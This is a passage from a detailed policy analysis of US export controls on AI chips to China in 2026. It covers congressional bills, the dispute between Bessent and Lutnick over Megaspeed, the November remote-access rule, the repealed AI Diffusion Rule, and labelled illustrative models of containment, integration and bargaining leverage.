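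Senators had put all three into their version of the defence bill in July, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the bill on 14 July because of the war in Iran and its cost. The House passed its version by only 216–212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Neither vote is a good measure of support for chip controls. *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that leading Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls in September while he was meeting Xi.

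The Nvidia scandal in November gave the measures new momentum. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's approval as the last one the package needed before it could go into the compromise defense bill. The text of the compromise came out five days after his endorsement. Both houses still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

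### Should the limits be law?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed the legislation on 15 November. "We have all the rules we need," he told Fox News. "We just need them enforced." Better enforcement would catch more smugglers, but it would not stop the administration from changing its own rules, which is what many of the sponsors fear. Yet the next day BIS filed its new rule on remote access and credited the Treasury with part of the work. Bessent may have been counting that rule among those the government already had.

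Many legislators also blame Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for weak enforcement, Stanciuc reports, so they have little reason to accept a promise to enforce the rules better. If enforcement is the main problem, that supports the Chip Security Act, which would give officials more information about where chips are.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act. He usually argues that a complete ban would help China's own chip industry. That argument applies better to the act's ban on the best chips than to its congressional review of H200 sales, because the review would leave some of the market open. Since the administration already withholds Blackwell chips, Nvidia would lose few current sales, but it would lose the chance to win permission to sell those chips over the next 18 months.

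Some of the public opposition looked coordinated. Khawam reports that about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks within two days, shortly before the January committee vote, and that two of the posts had the same typo. Mast blamed Nvidia. Nobody has shown who paid for the posts, if anyone did, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

Another objection is to putting the chip measures in the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues that Congress should leave them out to avoid harming the American industry. Supporters could answer that separate bills are much easier for a president to veto or for congressional leaders to delay.

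David Sacks, a White House adviser, objected that the AI OVERWATCH Act would reduce the president's authority. It would, but the effect on bargaining would depend on the type of limit. A firm ban would leave the president nothing to offer, because Beijing could not get the chips even with a deal. Congressional review might strengthen an offer by making access without a deal less likely. In the earlier invented example, a year's access was worth $10 billion to Beijing, but an offer of it was worth only $1 billion because Beijing thought a deal would raise its chance of access from 60% to 70%. If review cut those chances to 20% without a deal and 60% with one, the same offer would be worth $4 billion.

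Khawam thinks a fixed ban could outlast the reasons for it, because Congress is slow to repeal laws. He would prefer that Congress review sales of the best chips as well, with no emergency waiver. An administration could then quietly drop a proposed sale after learning that Congress objected. But he accepts that this works only if the administration is willing to treat congressional oversight as legitimate.

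Banks replies that his bill only writes Trump's own policy into law. That is a fair answer to the charge of hostility towards the president, at least for Blackwell chips, and the 18-month limit partly addresses the complaint about rigidity. His reply does not answer those who want the president to be free to change the policy, because the ban is meant to prevent that. The ban seems unlikely to hamper negotiators much in the near term. Greer said AI chips were not part of the September talks, so a temporary ban would mostly remove an offer that the administration says it is not making.

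## Why did the administration split over overseas data centres in November 2026?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips, and engineers in Beijing could train a model on them over the internet.

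BIS had for years treated cloud computing as outside the export regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this policy to a BIS opinion from January 2009. BIS repeated that view in 2014. It regarded an export as sending hardware or software abroad, or letting someone abroad download it, and cloud computing requires neither.

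By 2026 Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad. Senior officials disagreed over whether to put one data centre company, Megaspeed, on the Entity List, and whether to restrict the rental of chips to Chinese companies in general.

### What officials suspected Megaspeed of doing

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out the computing power. American officials suspect it of illegally diverting advanced chips to China, but this is unproven. Megaspeed said on 15 November that it complies with all applicable laws, including U.S. export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report.

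At the time, Megaspeed could generally let Chinese customers use chips in its data centres without breaking the law, but moving the same chips to China without a licence would have been a crime. Putting Megaspeed on the Entity List would have restricted its supplies but not those of other companies that rented chips to Chinese customers.

The case became a public scandal because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and resigned on 12 November. U.S. intelligence suspects her of being a Chinese agent, which is also unproven. The affair matters to chip policy mainly because a classified memo about the relationship had reached Trump and other officials in May, six months before the public knew.

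### Three approvals and no listing

Two Axios articles from 11 November are the main sources for what happened inside the administration. For *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, Caputo and Curi (2026) interviewed six senior people who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. Their sources said Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled it each time.

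White House and intelligence officials had been urging Lutnick to act against Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025, according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, drafted a memo on the company, and Lutnick received a copy by hand. When other officials raised Megaspeed with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, he told them it was "a decision for the secretary". Curi and Caputo also cite a New York Times report that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened.

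On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Lutnick met Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in the White House Situation Room. Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Lutnick said he would look into it, then muttered that he needed to check with the president. Someone suggested he do so that day.

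At about five o'clock the group went to the Oval Office, where Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned that the controls "will start a trade war with China". The others answered that China was already doing the things he feared. Caputo and Curi report that Trump then told the group to get it done, and that Lutnick, outside the room, offered to "develop some options and come back".

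Lutnick and the other officials disagreed about whether the United States still benefited from restraint. His warning was reasonable, because China had answered the subsidiaries rule of September 2025 with much broader rare-earth controls. Their reply was also fair, because China could still slow rare-earth shipments whenever it chose.

### How far to trust these accounts

Nearly all the detail comes from anonymous officials, and those who spoke seem to have sided with Bessent. He and Lutnick have been rivals since both wanted to be Treasury secretary. Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer denied the Situation Room exchange, telling Axios that the two secretaries "had no such conversation". She would not immediately comment on the other allegations, including Trump's three approvals.

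Two days later Bessent confirmed the policy disagreement on the record. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him telling CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of War and the trade representative's office had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen". The disagreement is therefore well established, though the dialogue is less certain.

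Bessent's explanation is incomplete, because a majority of the Entity List committee can add a company to the list. The trade representative has no seat on the committee. If the Treasury took part, three of the departments Bessent named (the Treasury, State and Defense) would have made a majority of the five members. If it did not, State and Defense would have been two of four and would have needed Energy's support. Bessent did not say whether anyone had called a vote. Commerce, as chair, could apparently have prevented a listing by taking no action.

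Any department on the committee could also have appealed, ultimately to Trump. If Trump did approve action in May, he had six months to notice that Commerce had not carried it out. One official told Axios that Lutnick had met Trump privately to change his mind, which would explain the delay. Or Trump's approvals may have been less firm than the sources believed. Either way, he shares responsibility for the inaction.

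Any official who feared upsetting talks with China also usually had an upcoming summit as a reason to wait. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and each reported approval came shortly before or after one of those meetings. The caution extended well beyond Megaspeed. According to Curi and Caputo, Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year.

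### What the November rule restricts

On 16 November, while Megaspeed was still unlisted, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires.

The main provision applies worldwide. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The same applies if the headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

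BIS also wanted to cover chips already abroad. If a data centre starts providing that much power to Chinese companies after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That threat will worry operators that need more Nvidia chips far more than those that already have enough.

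A second provision covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips bound for any of them now need a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The secretary of commerce can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, two posts that Rubio holds.

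The table applies these provisions to some invented cases.

| Case | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore company imports 1,000 B300s into Malaysia for European customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American company does the same | No | Exempt if the exporter reports it |
| An American company imports 1,000 B300s into Malaysia to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | The main provision has no exemption for U.S. companies |
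| A Norwegian company imports 100 B300s into Norway to rent to the same developer | No | Below the computing threshold |
| A Norwegian company imports 1,000 B300s into Norway for a Chinese online shop to recommend products | No | Recommendation systems are exempt |

The rule also affects Chinese chip designers. Factories outside China have to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless evidence shows otherwise. BIS has now narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence or, in some cases, has its parent company there. Huawei has obtained TSMC wafers despite earlier controls, so this provision may affect Chinese chip production as well as renting.

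The rule loosened the controls in one respect by formally repealing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and placed new controls on the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration had promised a replacement in May 2025 but took 18 months to issue one. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies in the meantime.

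### A low computing threshold

Morrison Foerster explains that a "significant volume" of computing power means chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. The limit is roughly 760 H200s or 200 B300s.

A data centre just under the limit, with 760 H200s, would have far too few chips to train a leading model. It would need more than ten years, instead of 90 days, to complete the 10^26-operation training run in the earlier example. It could still train smaller models or run inference. For example, it could run 95 copies of a trillion-weight model for Chinese customers, at eight H200s each.

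An operator might try to stay under the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. BIS anticipated this and counted together the chips in "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources and work as a unit. Large training runs need chips to exchange results constantly, so sites that trained a model together would probably count as linked. Separate sites could still serve a finished model, but an operator with a million H100-equivalents would need about 1,300 sites to keep each one under the limit.

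### How Chinese companies could keep renting

BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, but it applies a stricter presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants to buy advanced chips for its own data centre abroad. The company may therefore have a better chance of approval if it rents the chips, even though renting provides much the same computing power as buying.

The exemption for commercial recommendation systems could also be hard to police. These systems choose which videos or products to show each user, and some of China's largest AI developers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, run enormous ones. The same chips can train language models. A data centre's operator may know who is paying for the chips but not what the customer's programs do.

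BIS gave no similar exemption for other civilian work. Its rule is meant to undermine the ability of companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models, because such models could support military or intelligence activities. This is a broad argument for containment because it does not require a particular company to have any link to the Chinese military.

The legal basis may also be open to challenge. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that export controls do not clearly cover rented computing power. BIS tried to avoid this problem by requiring licences for the chips instead of the computing service. That approach is easier to defend for new shipments than for chips that a foreign company bought before the rule existed. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data centres contestable.

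### A BIS rule that BIS did not claim

BIS attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its press release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." An agency would normally take credit for a rule it was proud of, so the press release looks like an attempt by Commerce to distance itself from the rule.

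But Commerce does seem to have worked on such a rule. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might share a draft with industry by September. Shortly before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the rule and that it could help answer criticism. The Treasury and the council may have rewritten Commerce's draft or forced the department to publish it. Nobody has published the drafts, so it is hard to say how much each body contributed.

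According to those reports, officials were planning to restrict remote access at least three months before Huang resigned, so the Nvidia scandal probably affected the timing more than the idea. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Huang had been a key driver of the argument for selling chips to China and that the revelations had called that argument into question. That may be right politically, but Huang's conduct doesn't affect whether American sales slow Huawei down. Trump had said he would not mind Huang returning, and Huang was back in charge of Nvidia by 23 November.

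Koren also expected the rule to affect China much more than listing one company would. That is plausible because the rule covers every large foreign supplier of rented chips, including Megaspeed. As a Singapore company, Megaspeed now needs a licence to bring advanced chips into its home country, and another if it provides enough computing power to Chinese customers. A listing could still have covered goods that the rule does not.

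### The officials did not form two camps

The officials' positions on four related questions do not divide neatly between those who were tough on China and those who were not, although the dispute looked that way. An empty cell means that no clear position has been reported.

| Person | H200 sales to China | Remote access | Listing Megaspeed | New chip laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent | No further limits needed | For curbs; BIS credits his department with the rule | For | Against |
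| Lutnick | Has favoured selling China older chips | | Resisted it, sources say | |
| Rubio | | For curbs; his council is credited with the rule | For | |
| Trump | Approved them for a 25% charge | His administration issued the rule | Approved action, sources say | |
| Mast (House) | Wants Congress to review them | | | For |
| Moolenaar (House) | | Welcomed the rule | | |
| Cotton (Senate) | | Backs a law to control it | | For |

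Bessent fits neither camp. He wanted Megaspeed listed and remote access restricted, but he opposed new legislation and said sales of older chips such as the H200 needed no further limits. He has said the aim is to "de-risk", which officials generally use to mean reducing dangerous ties with China while continuing to trade.

His position is coherent if the main goal is to keep the best chips from Chinese companies. Renting abroad could give them access to Blackwell chips, which the United States refuses to sell to China, while licensed sales give them only H200s. His position is less coherent if limiting their total computing power matters more, because the chip sales that BIS has already approved could replace most of what they rent abroad.

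Lutnick was more consistent. He had hoped since 2025 to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and he feared that a crackdown would restart the trade war. These reasons for restraint come from different strategies. An official who wants to keep Chinese customers would object to restricting remote access even if Beijing did not retaliate, while one who mainly wants to protect a truce could accept it once the truce had ended. The reports of the Oval Office meeting mention only the fear of a trade war.

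Legislators from both parties support controlling remote access. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, as backers of the Senate bill. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, praised the rule for "closing dangerous export control loopholes".

### "They both are acceptable"

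When a reporter asked Trump about the dispute on 16 November, as he left for Asia, he said one side "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blowup with China". He added, "They both are acceptable but they are different views." Reuters had reported the week before that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out. Trump said he had no plans to replace Lutnick and took him on the trip.

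Trump's description was unfair to Bessent, who had led the trade negotiations with China and was content to leave H200 sales alone. Trump also attributed the disagreement to attitudes towards China, when much of it was about whether Commerce should carry out decisions he had reportedly already made.

A president can sensibly keep advisers who disagree, and uncertainty about what he will do may help in negotiations. But BIS has to judge individual applications, and the November rule leaves it wide discretion. An official who wants to avoid a quarrel with Beijing could approve many of the remote-access licences that another would refuse, and Trump's remark gives officials no guidance about which view should prevail. Companies planning data centres in Malaysia can't tell from it either.

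### Shenzhen, Miami and the next deadlines

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne notes that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings, so this rule may have been meant partly as leverage. A draft was reported in August, so officials probably did not invent the rule for the summit, but they could have chosen the release date with the summit in mind.

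China first responded on 17 November, when its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The warning gives some support to Lutnick's prediction, but much less than a trade war would.

After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. This appears to extend the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the two leaders reached at least a modest agreement on AI despite the new rule.

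China could most obviously retaliate by restricting critical minerals. It can delay rare-earth export licences quietly, so a slowdown in shipments would be better evidence of retaliation than official statements. But that evidence would still be ambiguous, because American companies were complaining of shortages before the rule.

The leaders will have another chance to talk in mid-December if Xi attends the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, nine days before BIS stops taking comments on the rule and more than five weeks before existing data centres must have their licences. Beijing can press for a looser rule while the truce is up for renewal. Washington could loosen it without repealing it, by approving more licences or raising the computing threshold.

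## Can one policy serve more than one aim?

The Trump administration has tried to serve all three aims at once. It has licensed H200s for China, withheld Blackwell chips, restricted remote access and bargained over export controls. People with different aims can back the same decision for a while, but each pair of aims conflicts at some point.

### Security limits that Washington might trade

Containment works best when everyone expects the limits to last, but limits give Washington leverage only if it would lift them in return for concessions. If the president would trade the ban on Blackwell chips for rare earths, for example, the ban protects the U.S. lead only until China makes a good enough offer.

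A supporter of containment could still accept a trade if China's concession was worth more than the lead the U.S. gave up. But Washington would be exchanging chips it cannot take back for rare-earth shipments that China can slow again.

The usual compromise is to keep some limits fixed and negotiate over others. The defence bill before Congress would ban Blackwell exports for 18 months and let the president approve H200 sales unless Congress blocked them. This would protect the limits on the strongest chips, but Beijing would probably concede the most to have those limits lifted. The compromise also depends on officials keeping the fixed limits in place, which they did not do with the H20 in 2025.

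### How good an American chip has to be

If Chinese companies are free to choose, they will keep buying American chips only while those chips are better than Huawei's. But better chips also let them do more AI work, which containment is meant to limit.

Suppose the best Chinese chip scores 20 on a performance index in year 0, the American chip offered to China scores 40 and the U.S. frontier chip scores 100. The Chinese chip gains 10 points a year and the frontier chip gains 20. Chinese companies buy the American chip only if it is at least 25% better than the Chinese one, and Washington raises the offered chip's score only as much as needed to keep them buying. The gap in the last two columns is the frontier chip's score divided by the score of the best chip Chinese companies can get.

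| Year | Best Chinese chip | Chip on offer | U.S. frontier chip | Gap if Washington raises the offer | Gap if the offer stays at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 120 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 140 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 62.5 | 160 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 60 | 75 | 180 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The first American chip on offer attracts buyers until year 2, when the Chinese chip catches up with it. Washington then has to offer a better chip every year or lose its customers. If it does, the gap is 2.4 by year 4. Otherwise the gap is 3.0, because Chinese companies that cannot buy a better American chip use the Chinese one.

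In this example, integration weakens containment fairly little by improving the chips Chinese companies can get, but it could weaken it much more by increasing how many they can get. If Chinese makers can supply only a million chips in year 4 and Chinese companies import another million, those companies' new compute would rise from 60 million points to 135 million.

The gap shrinks after year 1 because the Chinese chip improves faster in percentage terms than the frontier chip. If the frontier chip gained 50 points a year, the gap would stay at 4.0 from year 2, even with a rising offer. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chips to pull further ahead of Huawei's in 2027, so for now Washington could raise its offer somewhat and the gap would still grow.

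### Dependence and the threat of a cut-off

Keeping China dependent on American chips gives Washington leverage only if it might stop the sales, because the leverage comes from what China would then lose. But integration requires Chinese companies to trust that Washington won't stop them.

Under the earlier formula for the value of an offer, (q − p) × V, steady sales can make an offer of access less valuable even as they build dependence. Suppose dependence doubles the value of a year's access (V) from $10 billion to $20 billion, while steady sales raise Beijing's chance of access without a deal (p) from 20% to 85%. If the chance with a deal (q) is 90%, the offer's value falls from $7 billion to $1 billion. Washington could raise that value by threatening to cut off sales, but the threat would give Chinese companies a reason to move their software to Huawei's chips, and V would start to fall.

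The most coherent way to combine these aims would be to sell chips to China steadily for years and threaten to cut them off only in a grave crisis. Officials would have to keep chips out of ordinary trade disputes, which they did not do in 2025. Renting chips through American data centres would make the threat more immediate, but it would also give Beijing more reason to avoid depending on them.

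### Biden's AI Diffusion Rule

The most elaborate attempt to combine the aims was a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, where most buyers could get chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules.
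- Countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China, and Macau. The presumption of denial stayed in place for them.
- All other countries, where buyers could get chips up to various limits.

BIS explained that it had based its earlier controls on the danger of even small numbers of advanced chips reaching certain countries. The new rule addressed quantities large enough to train leading models, wherever the chips went. The table shows the main limits for the third group, with H100-equivalents calculated from total processing performance (TPP).

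| Buyer or country | Limit (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One company's small orders, per year, without a licence | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025–27 | 790 | 50,000 |
| The same country, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 | 100,000 |
| One approved data-centre company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

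Approved companies' chips did not count towards the country's limit. Cloud companies from the first group could get broader approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power in countries outside the first group, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

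The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between control, promotion and leverage, which are close to Winter-Levy's three strategies. The rule's limits kept the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries but let most ordinary sales continue, and a government could double its country's limit by agreeing to protect the chips. But the rule combined the aims mainly by applying them to different countries. It applied only containment to China, so officials did not have to decide how good a chip to sell there or what to ask in return.

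BIS also set the limits for approved data-centre companies at a fixed lag of about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. The limits therefore rose eightfold by 2027.

BIS wanted the country limit to allow any model short of the frontier, but it probably allowed some frontier models too. By the earlier calculation, 50,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 60 days. Kaplan later disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. Better algorithms had made the limit looser than BIS intended, though a country would still have had to devote all its chips to one run.

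Carnegie supported the rule's basic design but criticised its details. The first group of countries left out Israel, Poland, Switzerland and much of eastern Europe, and the rule gave other countries no way to join. India was likely to reach its limit quickly. Carnegie also considered the allowance for small orders too generous, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and collect 1,700 H100-equivalents through each. It suggested lowering the allowance to about 300.

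It also argued that pursuing any one aim alone would be worse. Extreme control would cut American companies off from foreign markets and from electricity in countries such as Canada and Norway, and might lead the Netherlands and Japan to stop cooperating on chipmaking equipment. Unrestricted promotion would let smuggling continue and give up influence over the Gulf states. Relying on leverage alone would leave officials with dozens of negotiations and thousands of licence decisions, more than they could handle.

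The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind and replace the Diffusion Rule. It stopped enforcing the rule but did not formally repeal it, so companies had to judge their own legal risk, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule to carry out the AI Action Plan. BIS had said that this rule would rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, and that the agency also intended to issue a simpler framework for exports. BIS withdrew the new rule on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

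The formal rescission came only with the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, and it was incomplete. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept an exception for companies that develop or make products with controlled chips. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

Carnegie warned in May 2025 that if Washington restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand, smuggling would probably move elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. In Carnegie's view, controlling one group of countries at a time leads back to something like a worldwide system. The November rule gives this view some support, because its list of high-risk countries includes Brazil.

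### Selling chips a fixed distance behind the frontier

The United States could also apply a fixed lag to China itself. One version is to sell Nvidia's fourth-best chip, as Lutnick was willing to do, and another is to sell a chip with half the frontier chip's performance. Companies and officials would then know roughly what China could buy next. But the rule ties the offer to American progress, which has little to do with what Chinese customers would accept.

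In the invented example, a two-year lag would let China buy a chip scoring 100 in year 2, when a score of 50 would be enough to keep customers. The gap would be only 1.4. If Chinese chips improved much faster, the same lag could mean that nobody wanted the chip on offer.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), proposed an alternative in an August 2025 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). His "rolling technical threshold" would allow sales of chips at most marginally better than the best chip China could make in commercially significant numbers. BIS would set the threshold using a yearly intelligence assessment. Moolenaar would also apply the threshold to remote access and cap China's total computing power at 10% of the U.S. total.

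Moolenaar usually criticizes chip sales, but he wanted both containment and integration. His threshold resembles the minimum offer in the example, and his overall limit addresses the problem of quantity, which he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". His proposal is more precise than a fixed lag but would be hard to apply.

The threshold depends on which Chinese chip officials choose. If "marginally better" means 25% faster, a threshold based on Huawei's 950DT would be a TPP of about 9,900, which excludes the H200. A threshold based on the older 910C would be about 15,800, which just about allows the H200. Moolenaar's letter names the 910C as China's leading chip, but many 910Cs contain TSMC processors and Korean memory, so officials could argue that China cannot make the chip alone.

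Estimates of Chinese production also vary. Moolenaar cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in China in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output that year at 800,000. Foreign components probably explain part of the difference, but officials would still have to decide which number to use.

The 10% limit could leave no room for sales. If the United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China, as Wang and Parrack estimate, China already has 11–14% of the U.S. total. The limit also works against integration in the long run. As Huawei made more chips, Nvidia would have to sell fewer to keep China under 10%, so American companies would lose customers just as Huawei became a serious competitor. And if BIS approved sales by formula, Beijing would have little reason to offer concessions to get them.

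### Licensed H200s and restricted renting

The present policy pursues different aims for different chips and means of access. In December 2025, Nellis of Reuters described the H200 decision as a marked break with the policy of both Biden and Trump's first administration. Eleven months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the remote-access rule and promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

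These measures, like Bessent's position, are consistent if the aim is to keep only the newest chips from China. But the November rule limits rentals by quantity, not by chip generation. A foreign data centre needs a licence to rent more than about 760 H200s to Chinese customers, even though BIS has reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to import up to 75,000 H200s each. Officials could also approve large rentals of Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies have almost no chance of importing.

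Officials who review applications could use the same rules to pursue any of the three aims. They could try to contain China by refusing nearly all large rentals, keep Chinese customers by approving many of them, or bargain by withholding approval until Beijing offers something in return.

The H200 limit is also fixed, so the offer will become less attractive as Huawei's chips improve. If AI Frontiers is right about when Huawei will match the H200, supporters of integration will want a better offer from about the end of 2027. But the defence bill, if it becomes law this month, would ban one until June 2028.

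### The beliefs behind each aim

Winter-Levy observed that people who expect dramatic advances in AI soon place more value on delaying a rival. According to Carnegie, the Diffusion Rule's premise was that larger scale would probably produce major breakthroughs within a decade. Someone who expects them within two or three years would be reluctant to trade chips for magnets, because the chips might matter most before the United States could find another magnet supplier.

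Beliefs about how fast China can replace American chips are harder to match with an aim. In an earlier letter, sent in July 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued for restricting the H20 partly because Nvidia could make it on a scale that Chinese competitors could not match. If that remains true, a ban reduces China's compute and takes little business from American companies in the long run. If China can replace the chips very quickly, neither a ban nor sales would achieve much. The case for integration is strongest between these extremes, and only if American sales would slow China's development of its own chips. If they would not, selling earns money but does not preserve China's dependence on American chips.

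People also disagree about how much compute matters to military power. MeriTalk reports that Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick in January 2026 about documents showing that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support. The support helped DeepSeek get high performance from the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made to fit the 2022 limits. China's military uses DeepSeek's models, and Moolenaar took this as a reason for stricter safeguards. The case is an example of the indirect route to the Chinese military that Bresnick describes, but it also shows that skilled engineers can make up for some of a chip's limits. The documents do not establish how much the models improved the military's capabilities.

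The last disagreement is about whether the United States should try to defeat China or manage a lasting competition with it. *Obscurity by Design* (Tanner Greer, 2025), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), sorts the views of Trump's supporters on this question, drawing on public debates and more than thirty interviews with officials, congressional staff and others.

Greer found that the choice between victory and détente depended less on people's view of China than on their confidence in American power. He described four geopolitical camps:

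- Primacists are confident and want to expand American power and keep the existing alliances.
- Prioritizers think resources are too limited for that, and want to concentrate on deterring China and reach a stable détente.
- Crusaders are confident too, but see a conflict between democracy and authoritarianism in which no lasting compromise is possible.
- Culture Warriors distrust the American foreign policy establishment and want a more modest role abroad.

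Greer lists chip export controls among the disputes that cut across the four camps, so views on them do not simply split into the first and third camps favouring containment and the other two favouring deals. A Prioritizer who wants détente may still want to keep chips from the Chinese military, because in that view détente depends on deterrence.

The economic debate that Greer describes may be a better guide to some disputes over chips. Techno-nationalists and Dynamists both think competition with China depends mainly on leading in new technology, though they disagree about subsidies. Industrialists and Trade Warriors care more about manufacturing as a whole. An Industrialist or Trade Warrior might willingly trade an older AI chip for a steady supply of magnets, while a Techno-nationalist would see a larger loss. Greer does not apply his groups to that trade, and he warns that many people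 belong to more than one group.

He also found that officials could support the same measure for incompatible reasons. He warned that policy can "collapse under the weight of conflicting aims". A member of Trump's transition team told him that Trump likes advisers with opposing views and wants to "pick the winner of each battle". The dispute between Bessent and Lutnick only partly fits that account, because Trump declined to pick a winner.

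The choice between containment and integration depends largely on how Beijing and Chinese companies would respond to a ban or to an offer of chips. But Greer's interviewees rarely discussed how China might respond to American policy unless he asked. He interviewed them at the start of Trump's second term, and officials have since seen China restrict rare earths and turn away H200s.
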